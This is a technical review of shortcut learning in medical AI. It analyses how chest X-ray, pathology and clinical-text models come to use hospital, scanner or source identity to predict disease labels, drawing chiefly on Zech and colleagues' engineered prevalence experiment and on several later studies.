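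None of the 20 models was fully robust. According to Ebbert and Della Corte's *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), scores in the preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. Linear classifiers could also identify which medical centre most patches came from using any model's embeddings, according to a figure caption reproduced in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*. The version of the study published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, uses the index for the embeddings and separate measures for the robustness of predictions, case retrieval and clustering.

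Grisi and colleagues found a weakness in the revised index. PathoROB's Camelyon dataset contains lymph node images from five Dutch centres, labelled as tumour or normal. The index uses only the 11 nearest neighbours of each patch, and for most patches in this dataset, every neighbour matches the patch in both centre and label or in neither. Those patches don't contribute to the score. Between 10% and 46% of patches did contribute, depending on the model, so the models' scores are based on different sets of patches.

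As an alternative, they proposed a margin that exists for every patch. Let d₁ be the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from another centre, and d₂ the average distance to the five nearest patches with different biology from the same centre. The margin is

(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

The margin is positive when patches with the same biology are closer together than patches from the same centre. Across the 20 models, the median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 and was positive for 13. The share of patches with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9.2% for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% for Hibou-L.

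The table gives results for six models that both teams tested. The ratios come from De Jong and colleagues, and the other columns come from Grisi and colleagues. The teams used different datasets, so the ratios are not directly comparable with the other columns. The centre-identification accuracy is that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, averaged over the centres.

| Model | Original ratio | Centre identified (Camelyon) | PathoROB index (Camelyon) | Median margin (Camelyon) | Patches with margin ≤ 0 |
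|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 94.4% | 0.75 | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 98.6% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 99.9% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 100% | 0.01 | −0.20 | 90.5% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.9% | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2% |

The margin ranks the 20 models in almost the same order as the index (rank correlation 0.95). Its main advantage is identifying the individual patches for which the centre dominates. Grisi and colleagues also tested DINOv2-B, a network trained on ordinary photographs. Its embeddings predicted the centre with 91% accuracy, so a network can pick up differences between laboratories without having trained on pathology images.

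Scores also depend heavily on the dataset. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report PathoROB indices for Phikon-v2 of 0.02 on Camelyon, 0.62 on images from the Cancer Genome Atlas and 0.77 on a collection of oesophageal cancers. They also show that much of the difference between centres can come from their scanners. Phikon-v2's embeddings formed a single cluster for the three Camelyon centres that used the same model of scanner, and separate clusters for the other two, which each had a different scanner.

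Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv then gave ten foundation models additional training to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2's index on Camelyon rose from 0.02 to 0.70, although the additional training used no data from the Camelyon centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports similar gains, with the indices of different models converging on about 0.9. However, embeddings can still contain information about the site when the index is high. Virchow2 had an index of 0.81 on Camelyon without any such training, and the centre could still be identified from its embeddings 95.7% of the time.

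### Encoding and use

A prediction need not depend on everything in a model's embedding. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make this argument about race and sex in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, and the argument applies equally to hospitals. They were responding to Gichoya and colleagues, who had frozen all but the final layer of a trained disease detector and trained a new final layer to predict the patient's race. The new layer predicted race successfully, and Gichoya and colleagues concluded that disease detectors risk using race in their predictions.

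Glocker and colleagues call this procedure the supervised prediction layer information test (SPLIT). They argue that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information. They compare SPLIT to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the final layer adds them to obtain the log-odds of pneumonia. Taking an image at Hospital A instead of Hospital B raises z₁ by 3 and lowers z₂ by 3. The difference z₁ − z₂ rises by 6, so a new final layer can easily learn to identify the hospital. The sum is unchanged, so the hospital has no effect on the predicted probability of pneumonia, even though the prediction uses both numbers and both contain information about the hospital. If Hospital A's images instead had values of z₁ and z₂ that were each higher by 3, the log-odds would rise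 by 6, which is a large site offset, but a new final layer could identify the hospital just as well as in the first case.

Glocker and colleagues propose three further checks. One is to train a network on disease, race and sex together and see whether the features for each task point in the same direction. Another is to plot the main directions of variation in the embeddings and outputs, and test whether patient groups differ along them. The third is to resample the test set so that the groups have similar ages and disease rates, because the test data alone can make performance differ between groups.

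Their own results illustrate why resampling is needed. At a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 20% for the label "no finding" in CheXpert, the rate among Black patients was 23% before resampling and 20% after. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the rate among Black patients was 16% before resampling and 18% after, so some of that difference remained unexplained. These checks are more informative than SPLIT alone, but they are indirect, because none of them changes a patient's group while keeping the rest of the image the same. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* instead measures whether stronger encoding of an attribute goes with larger differences in performance between groups.

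De Jong and colleagues doubt that encoding the centre can be separated so cleanly from using it in pathology. Patients differ between centres, so the features that represent the centre are likely to overlap with those that represent disease. A nearest-neighbour classifier also has no final layer that could learn to ignore the centre. The centre clearly affected the predictions of such a classifier when it used Phikon-v2's embeddings. More than 95% of the closest neighbours responsible for its errors came from the same centre as the misclassified patch, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

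A linear classifier can give little weight to features that identify the centre, but de Jong and colleagues found that it tended to fail on the same patches that the nearest-neighbour method misclassified because of the centre. This suggests that the centre influenced the linear classifier too, though the evidence is weaker than for the nearest-neighbour method because some patches may be hard for any method.

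Other results show that a model can strongly encode the source of an image and still perform well. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven foundation models on nine prostate slides, all from one institution. HistoEncoder's embeddings identified the slide most accurately (90.3%), but the model was also the best at grading cancer on slides left out of training (59.7%). Virchow2 scored lower on both, at 81.0% and 47.2%. Nine slides are too few for a firm comparison. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that several foundation models, including Virchow, were encouragingly robust to changes of stain and scanner, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

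How strongly a model encodes the centre may still indicate how vulnerable classifiers later built on it will be. Grisi and colleagues found that models with higher margins lost less accuracy when they deliberately linked the centre to the label in a classifier's training data, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. Researchers can calculate the margin before training such a classifier.

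## The engineered prevalence experiment

Zech and colleagues could not tell from the original Mount Sinai and NIH collections whether a network used a hospital's identity to predict pneumonia, because the collections differed in much more than their pneumonia rates. They therefore built training sets in which they chose each hospital's rate. They expected a wide gap between the rates to improve a network's results at those two hospitals but not at a third.

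### Five cohorts

The researchers drew five samples, which they called engineered prevalence cohorts, from the Mount Sinai and NIH collections. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, or 1,000 positives among 20,000 patients. The cohorts differed only in how those positives were divided between the hospitals. A cohort's name gives the hospital with the higher rate (MSH is Mount Sinai) and the size of the gap.

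| Cohort | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | Positives (Mount Sinai / NIH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSH Severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 990 / 10 |
| MSH Mild | 9% | 1% | 900 / 100 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 500 / 500 |
| NIH Mild | 1% | 9% | 100 / 900 |
| NIH Severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 10 / 990 |

The study's abstract describes the mild cohorts as having a tenfold difference. Their prevalences differ by a factor of 9 and their odds by a factor of 9.8. In the severe cohorts, the odds differ by a factor of 110. The factor in the original data was about 43, so ordinary pooling had already produced a larger gap than in the mild cohorts, though a smaller one than in the severe cohorts.

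Zech and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 network on each cohort in the same way. Each network started from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs, and training stopped after three passes through the data without improvement on the tuning images. Patients stayed in their training, tuning and test groups from the earlier analyses. Each cohort therefore supplied about 14,000 examples for training, 2,000 for tuning and 4,000 for the internal test. The external test used all 3,807 Indiana images.

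### What the constraints rule out

Pooling data from two hospitals normally gives a network more training images, which can improve it whether or not it recognises the hospital. Every cohort in this experiment had 20,000 patients, so training-set size cannot explain differences between the networks. Half the patients came from each hospital, so no network had more exposure to Mount Sinai's scanners or anatomy than another. This even split also keeps the site-only baseline comparable between cohorts.

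Fixing the overall prevalence gave every network the same number of positives to learn from. Otherwise, a cohort with more pneumonia might have produced a better detector simply because it contained more cases. A low overall rate was hard to avoid because the NIH's 112,120 radiographs included only 1,353 positives, which limited the rate among 10,000 NIH patients to at most 13.5%.

They also sampled so that men and women had the same prevalence of pneumonia, which prevents a network from predicting the label from sex alone. They did not do this for age or scanner type, so both remain tied to the hospital in all five cohorts. Mount Sinai's patients were 16 years older on average, and a network that recognised the hospital by its older patients would still be relying on site identity. Of the Mount Sinai radiographs with a recorded scanner type, 80% came from portable machines. The NIH data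 do not record scanner type, as the study's first author notes in a plain-language article, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*

A network might give Mount Sinai's patients higher scores because they look more ill in general, without having learned anything about the hospital's pneumonia rate. The experiment addresses this by including prevalence gaps in both directions. In the NIH Mild and NIH Severe cohorts, such scoring would lower the AUC, because most of the positives come from NIH, where patients look healthier.

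### Results at the training hospitals

| Cohort | Internal AUC (95% interval) | Indiana AUC (95% interval) | Difference | P value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSH Severe | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) | 0.258 | <0.001 |
| MSH Mild | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) | 0.210 | <0.001 |
| Balanced | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) | 0.007 | 0.880 |
| NIH Mild | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) | 0.104 | 0.027 |
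| NIH Severe | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) | 0.166 | <0.001 |

Every cohort with a prevalence gap produced a higher internal AUC than the Balanced cohort, and in each direction the severe gap produced a higher AUC than the mild one. Zech and colleagues compared each of these four cohorts with Balanced and found P = 0.002 for NIH Mild and P < 0.001 for the other three.

The improvement looks even larger at a screening threshold. *Confounding variables may degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the study, reports the share of negatives each network classified correctly at a threshold that caught about 95% of the positives. On the internal test, the share was 28.9% for Balanced, 49.7% for MSH Mild and 67.4% for MSH Severe. A developer who saw only those figures would think that the MSH Severe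 network could spare more than twice as many healthy patients a false alarm as the Balanced network.

Interpreting the internal AUCs requires knowing what was in the test sets. The article says only that the researchers kept their earlier splits. The preprint labels the internal test sets "engineered" and gives their sizes, from 3,838 to 3,960 images, which is close to a fifth of 20,000. Their overall prevalence follows from the published accuracy, sensitivity (the share of positives caught) and specificity (the share of negatives correctly classified), because

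accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

For MSH Severe, this gives 0.690 = 0.953π + 0.674(1 − π), so the prevalence π is about 5.7%. The same calculation gives prevalences between 4.7% and 5.7% for the other four test sets, compared with about 10.7% in the original joint test set.

The preprint's figures do not divide the test positives by hospital, but the AUCs show that the test set almost certainly had the prevalence gap too. Suppose both hospitals had a prevalence of 5% in the test set. Half of all pairs would then compare patients at the same hospital, and a network that had learned the severe offset would rank perhaps 74% of them correctly. In another quarter of pairs, the positive would come from the favoured hospital, and the network would rank nearly all of them correctly. It would rank nearly all of the last quarter wrongly. Its AUC would be about 0.62,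 far below the observed 0.849 and 0.899.

Each network therefore had its own test set, with the same kind of prevalence gap between hospitals as its training set, so a higher AUC could reflect the test set as well as the network. Zech and colleagues do not report how the Balanced network performed on the MSH Severe test set. Its AUC might have exceeded 0.739 there because Mount Sinai's patients look sicker and so receive higher scores. But those higher scores would then have pulled its AUC below 0.739 on the NIH Severe test set, where pneumonia is more common among the NIH patients. The AUC rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the networks had learned which hospital that was.

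### How close the networks came to an ideal combination

A network that did not use the hospital would have stayed at about 0.739 in every cohort. One that used only the hospital would have scored 0.758 in the severe cohorts and 0.711 in the mild ones, by the formula for the site-only baseline. All four networks trained with a gap scored higher than both baselines, so they must have combined the hospital with evidence that distinguishes patients within a hospital.

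Zech and colleagues did not publish the best AUC that such a combination could reach. The calculation below, which is not part of their study, estimates it for comparison using their published figures. It assumes that the network identifies the hospital without error, and that the evidence from the findings follows normal curves of equal spread in patients with and without pneumonia. It also assumes that the findings are equally informative at both hospitals, with a within-site AUC of 0.739, the Balanced network's internal result.

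Let d be the distance between the centres of the two normal curves, in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

An AUC of 0.739 corresponds to d = 0.91. In log-odds, the evidence averages +d²/2 among positives and −d²/2 among negatives, with a standard deviation of d in each group. The evidence for a random positive therefore exceeds the evidence for a random negative by d² = 0.82 on average, with a standard deviation of d√2 = 1.28.

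The ideal predictor adds the site offset to the evidence. Let Δ be the difference between the two hospitals' offsets, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. It is 4.70 in the severe cohorts and 2.28 in the mild ones. When the positive comes from the hospital with more pneumonia and the negative from the other, the predictor ranks the pair correctly with probability

Φ((0.82 + Δ) / 1.28)

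If the hospitals of the two images are swapped, Δ is subtracted from the positive image's advantage and the probability is Φ((0.82 − Δ) / 1.28). If both images come from the same hospital, the offsets cancel and the probability is 0.739. The numbers of positives and negatives at each hospital determine the share of each type of pair.

| Pair of one positive and one negative | Share (severe) | Ranked correctly (severe) | Share (mild) | Ranked correctly (mild) |
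|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 47.5% | 73.9% | 48.3% | 73.9% |
| Positive from the high-prevalence hospital, negative from the other | 52.1% | over 99.9% | 46.9% | 99.2% |
| Positive from the low-prevalence hospital, negative from the other | 0.5% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| All pairs | 100% | 87.1% | 100% | 82.8% |

The ideal AUC is therefore about 0.87 for a severe gap and 0.83 for a mild one. The observed AUCs, averaged over the two directions, were 0.874 and 0.834. Across the 95% interval of the Balanced AUC, the ideal ranges from 0.86 to 0.89 for the severe gap and from 0.81 to 0.85 for the mild one. Both observed averages fall within those ranges.

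The same method can be applied to the original data, where the pooled network had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. With those two values and the natural difference in prevalence, the ideal AUC on the joint test set is 0.929, compared with the network's actual AUC of 0.931.

Both MSH cohorts scored above the ideal and both NIH cohorts scored below it, a difference the averages don't show. This is probably because pneumonia was easier to rank at Mount Sinai. In a severe cohort, nearly all the within-hospital pairs come from the hospital that has the positives. If the pairs between hospitals behave as in the table, an overall AUC of 0.899 requires a within-hospital AUC of about 0.80 at Mount Sinai, and 0.849 requires about 0.69 at the NIH. The pooled network's results on the original data differed in the same direction.

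Once the offsets are large enough to decide most comparisons between hospitals, changing their size hardly affects the AUC, so agreement with the ideal does not show that the networks had learned offsets of the correct size. In the severe cohorts, a network with half the correct difference between its offsets would reach an AUC of 0.868 instead of 0.871. In the mild cohorts, half the difference gives 0.816 and twice the difference gives 0.826, compared with the ideal 0.828. Measuring the offsets would require the predicted probabilities, for example each network's average prediction at each hospital.

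The results show that the networks relied more on the hospital when it was a better predictor of the label. The researchers changed only where the positives came from, and the internal AUC rose with the difference in prevalence between the hospitals, whichever hospital had the higher prevalence. It rose by about as much as using the hospital as a predictor should add.

How much site identity adds also depends on the disease. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* shows heatmaps from a network trained on NIH images. In one radiograph that the network ranked at the 97.5th percentile for pneumonia risk, the strongest evidence came from the lower edges of the frame, while two suspicious areas of the lung counted against pneumonia. To detect an enlarged heart, the network used the heart itself, along with the marker and the word "PORTABLE". The article suggests that networks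 rely more on such cues when the disease is harder to see. A few selected images are weak evidence for this, but the calculation also supports it. The severe prevalence gap adds 0.13 to the ideal AUC when the findings alone give 0.739, but would add only 0.02 if they gave 0.95. Pneumonia was therefore a favourable choice for demonstrating the effect, and the gains would probably be smaller for a more visible disease.

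### Results at Indiana

The four networks trained with a prevalence gap all had lower AUCs at Indiana than the Balanced network. The average was 0.677 for the mild cohorts and 0.662 for the severe ones, against 0.732 for Balanced. Zech and colleagues concluded that networks relied on the hospital more when it was more predictive, and that this led to poor performance on external data. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

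Indiana had only 39 positive images, so the 95% intervals there are 0.17 to 0.20 wide, and all five include an AUC of 0.70. The published P values compare a cohort's internal AUC either with the Balanced cohort's internal AUC or with its own AUC at Indiana, so none of them tests whether two cohorts differ at Indiana.

The largest difference in AUC at Indiana, between Balanced and MSH Severe, is 0.091. Based on the intervals, the P value would be roughly 0.15 if the errors in the two AUCs were independent. However, the networks scored the same images, so their errors were probably correlated, and a correlation above about 0.5 would bring the P value below 0.05. Settling this would take a paired test on the networks' individual scores. The ordering of the cohorts is also weak evidence, since Balanced would come first one time in five by chance if all five networks were equally good.

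Much of the difference between the internal and external results comes from the rise in internal AUC. For MSH Severe, the AUC was 0.258 higher on the internal test than at Indiana. Of that difference, 0.160 came from a rise in internal AUC relative to the Balanced network, 0.091 came from a fall at Indiana relative to the same network, and 0.007 was already present in the Balanced network. For NIH Mild, the rise accounts for 0.068 and the fall for 0.029. The small P values therefore show that the internal gain did not carry over, as expected in a test at a single hospital, but not that training with a gap made a network worse at Indiana.

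If the networks did become worse on Indiana's images, site identity is not the only possible cause. The site offset could lower the AUC only if some of Indiana's images resembled Mount Sinai's and others resembled the NIH's. If Indiana's images were split evenly between the two, regardless of illness, the assumptions above would give an AUC of 0.62 after training on a severe gap and 0.65 after a mild one, close to what the researchers observed. But when they plotted the main directions of variation in the images' features, Mount Sinai's images were largely separate from both Indiana's and the NIH's, so an even split is unlikely.

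The networks may instead have learned pneumonia from too narrow a set of cases. Moving positives from one hospital to the other changes both the prevalence gap and the mix of pneumonia cases in the training data, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The MSH Severe network had about seven NIH positives in its training data, while the Balanced network had about 350 from each hospital. Networks trained on one hospital's whole collection reached 0.725 (NIH) and 0.756 (Mount Sinai) at Indiana, so learning from a single hospital's cases need not reduce performance much, although those networks also had many more training images.

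The amount of training data may affect performance at a new hospital more than the prevalence gap does. The network trained on the full pooled data, with about 11,000 positives instead of 700, had an AUC of 0.815 at Indiana. This was higher than any of the five networks trained on engineered cohorts, even though the natural difference in odds in the pooled data fell between those of the mild and severe cohorts. Discarding most of a pooled dataset to balance its prevalences could therefore reduce performance more than the balancing improves it, though this comparison is also uncertain because Indiana had only 39 positives.

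The screening thresholds show how much a few patients affect the Indiana results. Zech and colleagues chose thresholds that missed one of the 39 positives. The Balanced network then correctly classified 4.8% of the negatives, compared with 10.2% for MSH Severe and 16.7% for NIH Mild. This ranking differs from the ranking by AUC, and it depends almost entirely on how each network scored its two lowest-ranked positives.

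### Labels and the scope of the design

The three hospitals used different labelling methods, so internal and external AUCs measure performance on slightly different tasks. *On the limits of cross-domain* (2020) reports on a model trained on NIH data whose AUC for pneumonia was 0.73 on NIH images and 0.83 on the Spanish collection PadChest, while its AUC for lung nodules fell from 0.81 to 0.74. Moving to a new hospital can therefore raise an AUC as well as lower it. The close match between the Balanced network's two results, 0.739 and 0.732, could be partly a coincidence, with clearer labels or easier patients at Indiana offsetting a loss from other causes. Comparisons between cohorts at Indiana avoid this problem because all five networks were tested on the same images and labels.

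Label errors also affect the prevalences. The preprint gives results from a test of the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports. On 122 reports, the software recognised 34 of the 41 that a person had marked positive for pneumonia and 74 of the 81 marked negative. If those rates held across the collection, a person would have marked about 9% of the software's negatives as positive. The software labelled 9,990 Mount Sinai patients in the NIH Severe cohort negative, so about 900 of them might have had reports suggesting pneumonia. Their real rate would then be near 9%, about the same as the labelled rate at the NIH.

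This estimate is rough because it depends on 41 reports, and the researchers later retrained the software on all 405 hand-labelled ones. A poor match between labels and disease would not weaken the internal result, because training fits a network to the labels. But the experiment engineered differences in labels between the cohorts, and these may have been quite different from the differences in illness.

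Zech and colleagues did not commit to an analysis plan in advance, although they state that the article describes all the analyses they performed. They also judged every P value against 0.05. Selective analysis is unlikely to explain the internal gains, because they are so large and regular. The comparison of NIH Mild's internal and external results is less secure, because its P value of 0.027 would not be significant after a standard correction for five comparisons.

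The study also reports a single AUC for each cohort. The intervals account for random variation in which images were in the test set, but not for variation from drawing a different cohort or retraining the network. Repeated runs would have shown how much of the difference between, for example, NIH Mild and NIH Severe was stable.

All five cohorts came from the same two hospitals, whose images a network could tell apart almost perfectly. Every external result came from one outpatient collection. The experiment varied how well the hospital predicted the label but not how easily a network could recognise the hospital. Experiments on other data are needed to test whether the same dependence would appear if the hospital were harder to recognise or the disease were different.

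## Later experiments that vary the link between site and label

Zech and colleagues tested each network from the engineered cohorts on images with the same prevalence gap as its training data, so a higher AUC could come from the test set as well as from the network. Most later experiments test on data in which the source is not associated with the label. They also cover other diseases, clinical notes and tissue slides, and some use cues that are harder to recognise than a hospital.

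### Why a test without the link is more informative

The invented Hospitals A and B have pneumonia rates of 40% and 10%. Suppose a network ranks patients within each hospital with an AUC of 0.80, identifies the hospital perfectly and adds the correct site offset. If the evidence from the findings follows normal curves, as in the earlier calculations, its AUC on an internal test is about 0.85. A network that doesn't use the hospital's identity but detects pneumonia better from the lungs could also reach 0.85, so the internal test could not distinguish the two.

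Now suppose the test set has equal numbers of images from the two hospitals, with a pneumonia rate of 25% at each. Knowing the hospital no longer helps to predict the label, so the offset can only worsen the ranking. The network that uses the hospital falls to 0.75, while the one that ignores it stays at 0.85.

The offset can do only limited damage to the AUC. It cancels in the half of the pairs that come from the same hospital, helps in a quarter and hurts in a quarter. Even an offset large enough to decide every comparison between hospitals therefore leaves an AUC of

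A/2 + 1/4

where A is the AUC within each hospital. For A = 0.80, the lowest possible value is 0.65. A network that scores lower must also have become worse at ranking patients within a hospital.

A test at a single outside hospital, such as Indiana, also removes the advantage of knowing the hospital, but it introduces unfamiliar machines, patients and labelling rules. A balanced test at the training hospitals avoids those changes, so they cannot be the reason if the score falls.

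### A perfect link in training

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, made the link as strong as possible by using skewed training sets in which the disease label matched a patient attribute exactly. If the attribute was female sex, for example, every patient with the disease was a woman and every patient without it was a man. They compared networks trained on these sets with networks trained on sets of similar size that had no such link. They tested both on the same patients, among whom the attribute and the disease were unrelated. A network can use sex in the same way as a hospital or scanner if it is visible in the image, although sex is not a source of data.

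Networks that Jabbour and colleagues trained to identify a patient's sex from a radiograph had AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00. The table shows what happened when sex matched the disease label in training. The team ran the experiment with heart failure in patients with acute respiratory failure at one large hospital, and with pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The last column, which is not from the study, applies the formula above and assumes that half of the test patients are women.

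| Data | AUC without the link | AUC with the link | Lowest AUC an offset alone could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital (heart failure) | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR (pneumonia) | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| CheXpert (pneumonia) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The MIMIC-CXR network scored far below the value in the last column, so it must also have ranked patients of the same sex poorly. It had learned very little about pneumonia. A large offset could explain the whole drop at the single hospital, but that test set had only 111 patients, so the estimate is imprecise.

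Jabbour and colleagues also checked whether the disease scores predicted the attribute better than the disease. In further runs at the single hospital, a network trained on the sex-skewed images had an AUC of 0.59 for heart failure, but its heart failure scores distinguished women from men with an AUC of 0.92. When the attribute was a body mass index of 30 or more, the AUCs were 0.55 for heart failure and 0.81 for the attribute.

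Skewing the training data lowered performance for almost every attribute tested. The drop was statistically significant even for marital status and insurance type in MIMIC-CXR, which networks could identify with AUCs of only 0.65 and 0.70. Pacemakers were the exception, but only 9% of the patients had one and the estimate was very uncertain. For age, the drop was significant in the two larger datasets but not at the single hospital (P = 0.20).

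If every training patient with heart failure is a woman and every patient without it is a man, the labels for heart failure and for sex are identical. A developer who wanted a sex classifier would use the same images and labels, and every training step would be the same. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two tasks, and adding more data with the same perfect link would not help.

The network then relies on whichever cue is easier to use. Sex also has an advantage if heart failure is hard to see in some patients, because a rule based on sex fits every training label. If the link between sex and heart failure were weaker, the training set would include some men with heart failure and some women without it, and each of them would raise the loss of a network that relied on sex alone.

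### The same images with a different blur

Like the engineered cohorts, the skewed sets changed which patients were in the training data as well as the strength of the link. Jabbour and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on a fixed set of training images. They blurred the images slightly with a Gaussian filter, and the strength of the blur depended on the heart failure label.

The researchers chose three pairs of filter strengths, which a network could tell apart with AUCs of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.98. For each pair, they trained heart failure detectors from two starting networks, one trained only on ordinary photographs and the other also trained to recognise 14 findings in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Without a link between blur and disease, the heart failure AUC was 0.82.

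| AUC for identifying the filter | Heart failure AUC, photographs only | Heart failure AUC, with chest radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The link was perfect in all six cases, but the AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.83. For the network that had already learned from chest radiographs, the AUC did not fall when the filters were hard to distinguish, and it fell further as they became easier to distinguish. How much a network relies on a source therefore depends on how well the source predicts the label, how easily the network can recognise the source, and what the network has already learned.

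### A fixed link in training and a changing one in the test

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, kept a moderate link in the training data and varied the link in the test data. They use the term "confounding by provenance" for a model's tendency to associate features that reveal a text's source with the label rate at that source. Their measure of the link is

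α = P(positive | source 1) / P(positive | source 0)

so α is 1 when the two sources have the same prevalence.

Ding and colleagues used 4,405 extracts from clinical notes describing patients' social histories. The University of Washington supplied 2,528 from patients with chronic pain, and the other 1,877 came from the intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. The task was to find documented drug abuse, which annotators had marked in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes. The researchers think this difference probably reflects how the project selected notes for annotation, not how common drug abuse was at the two sites.

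Every training set had 2,000 notes, with a positive rate of 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, so α was 0.4. Every test set had 500 notes, with α anywhere from 0 to 10. Ding and colleagues also varied MIMIC's share of the notes from 10% to 90%, but kept that share and the overall positive rate the same in training and testing. They excluded combinations for which they had too few notes and ran each of the remaining 1,287 settings five times.

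With equal numbers of notes from the two sources, the overall positive rate is 35%. The positive rates in the test set then change with α as follows.

| α in the test set | Washington | MIMIC | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 20% | Same link |
| 1 | 35% | 35% | No link |
| 10 | 6.4% | 63.6% | Link reversed |

They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged notes that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positive notes that the model flags. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the overall positive rate, so scores would not be comparable if that rate changed between the training and test sets.

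The simplest classifier used only the presence or absence of each word. In the reported settings, its AUPRC ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 and declined as α rose above its training value. Classifiers using embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a small language model, scored as low as 0.82. These losses are much smaller than those Jabbour and colleagues reported, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The link between site and label in the training data was also weaker, and notes that mention drug abuse often do so in plain words.

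A sweep provides more information than a single test without the link. It also covers cases where the link is reversed and the source misleads the model. However, a sweep changes which notes are positive, so if the MIMIC notes were harder to classify, scores would fall as α rose, even for a model that ignored the source.

The team's follow-up, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023), helps to rule out a difference in difficulty between the sources as the explanation. With a training α of 0.33, performance again fell as α rose in the test set. With a training α of 3, the pattern roughly reversed. The effect of a difference in difficulty would not change direction with the training data.

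The follow-up also compared language models by fitting a straight line to AUPRC against the logarithm of the test α. A slope of zero means that performance does not depend on the link. With an overall positive rate of 48%, the absolute slope was 0.044 for Sentence-BERT and 0.024 for Llama 2, a much larger language model from Meta. With a positive rate of 72%, Llama 2's slope was only slightly smaller than that of the simple list of words (0.013 against 0.016). Llama 2's slope was not zero at either rate, so extensive pretraining on text did not stop the classifier from using the source. A pair of hate speech datasets gave a similar pattern.

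### Combining hospitals without changing their prevalences

Developers usually pool datasets as they find them. Compton and colleagues tested this practice with the four radiograph collections from their crop experiment. They trained one network on a single dataset and another on that dataset plus a second, then tested both on unseen images from the two hospitals. Four starting datasets, three possible additions and nine labels gave 108 settings, and they trained each network three times.

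They divided the test images into four groups, the positives and negatives from each hospital, and reported the lowest of the four accuracies, called worst-group accuracy. The test images kept their natural prevalences, but these did not affect the result because the accuracy within a group does not depend on how many images it contains. Worst-group accuracy therefore has the main advantage of a test in which site and label are not linked.

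Suppose a network classified images by hospital alone, calling every image from Hospital A positive and every image from Hospital B negative. In the invented example, it would correctly classify A's 400 positives and B's 900 negatives, which form the "shortcut group". It would misclassify A's 600 negatives and B's 100 positives, which form the "leftover group". Its overall accuracy would be 65%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

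Adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group, as it would if the network had begun to use the hospital to predict the label. Better recognition of the disease would not explain this pattern, because it would not lower accuracy in either group. A general tendency to answer "no disease" would not explain it well either, because each group contains positives from one hospital and negatives from the other.

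The networks probably also used the hospital in many of the settings that improved. After pooling, the lowest accuracy was within the leftover group in 92 of all 108 settings. In the settings that improved, the benefit of the additional images may have outweighed the harm. When Compton and colleagues cut the pooled training sets to the size of the original dataset, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings.

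The effect also varied by disease. Adding another hospital's data almost always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart but rarely for pneumonia, although the prevalence of both differs widely between the datasets. Pneumonia was harder to detect, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.16 compared with 0.36 for an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that using the hospital as a cue helps a network more when the disease is harder to see. They note that differences in labelling between the datasets could also explain the contrast.

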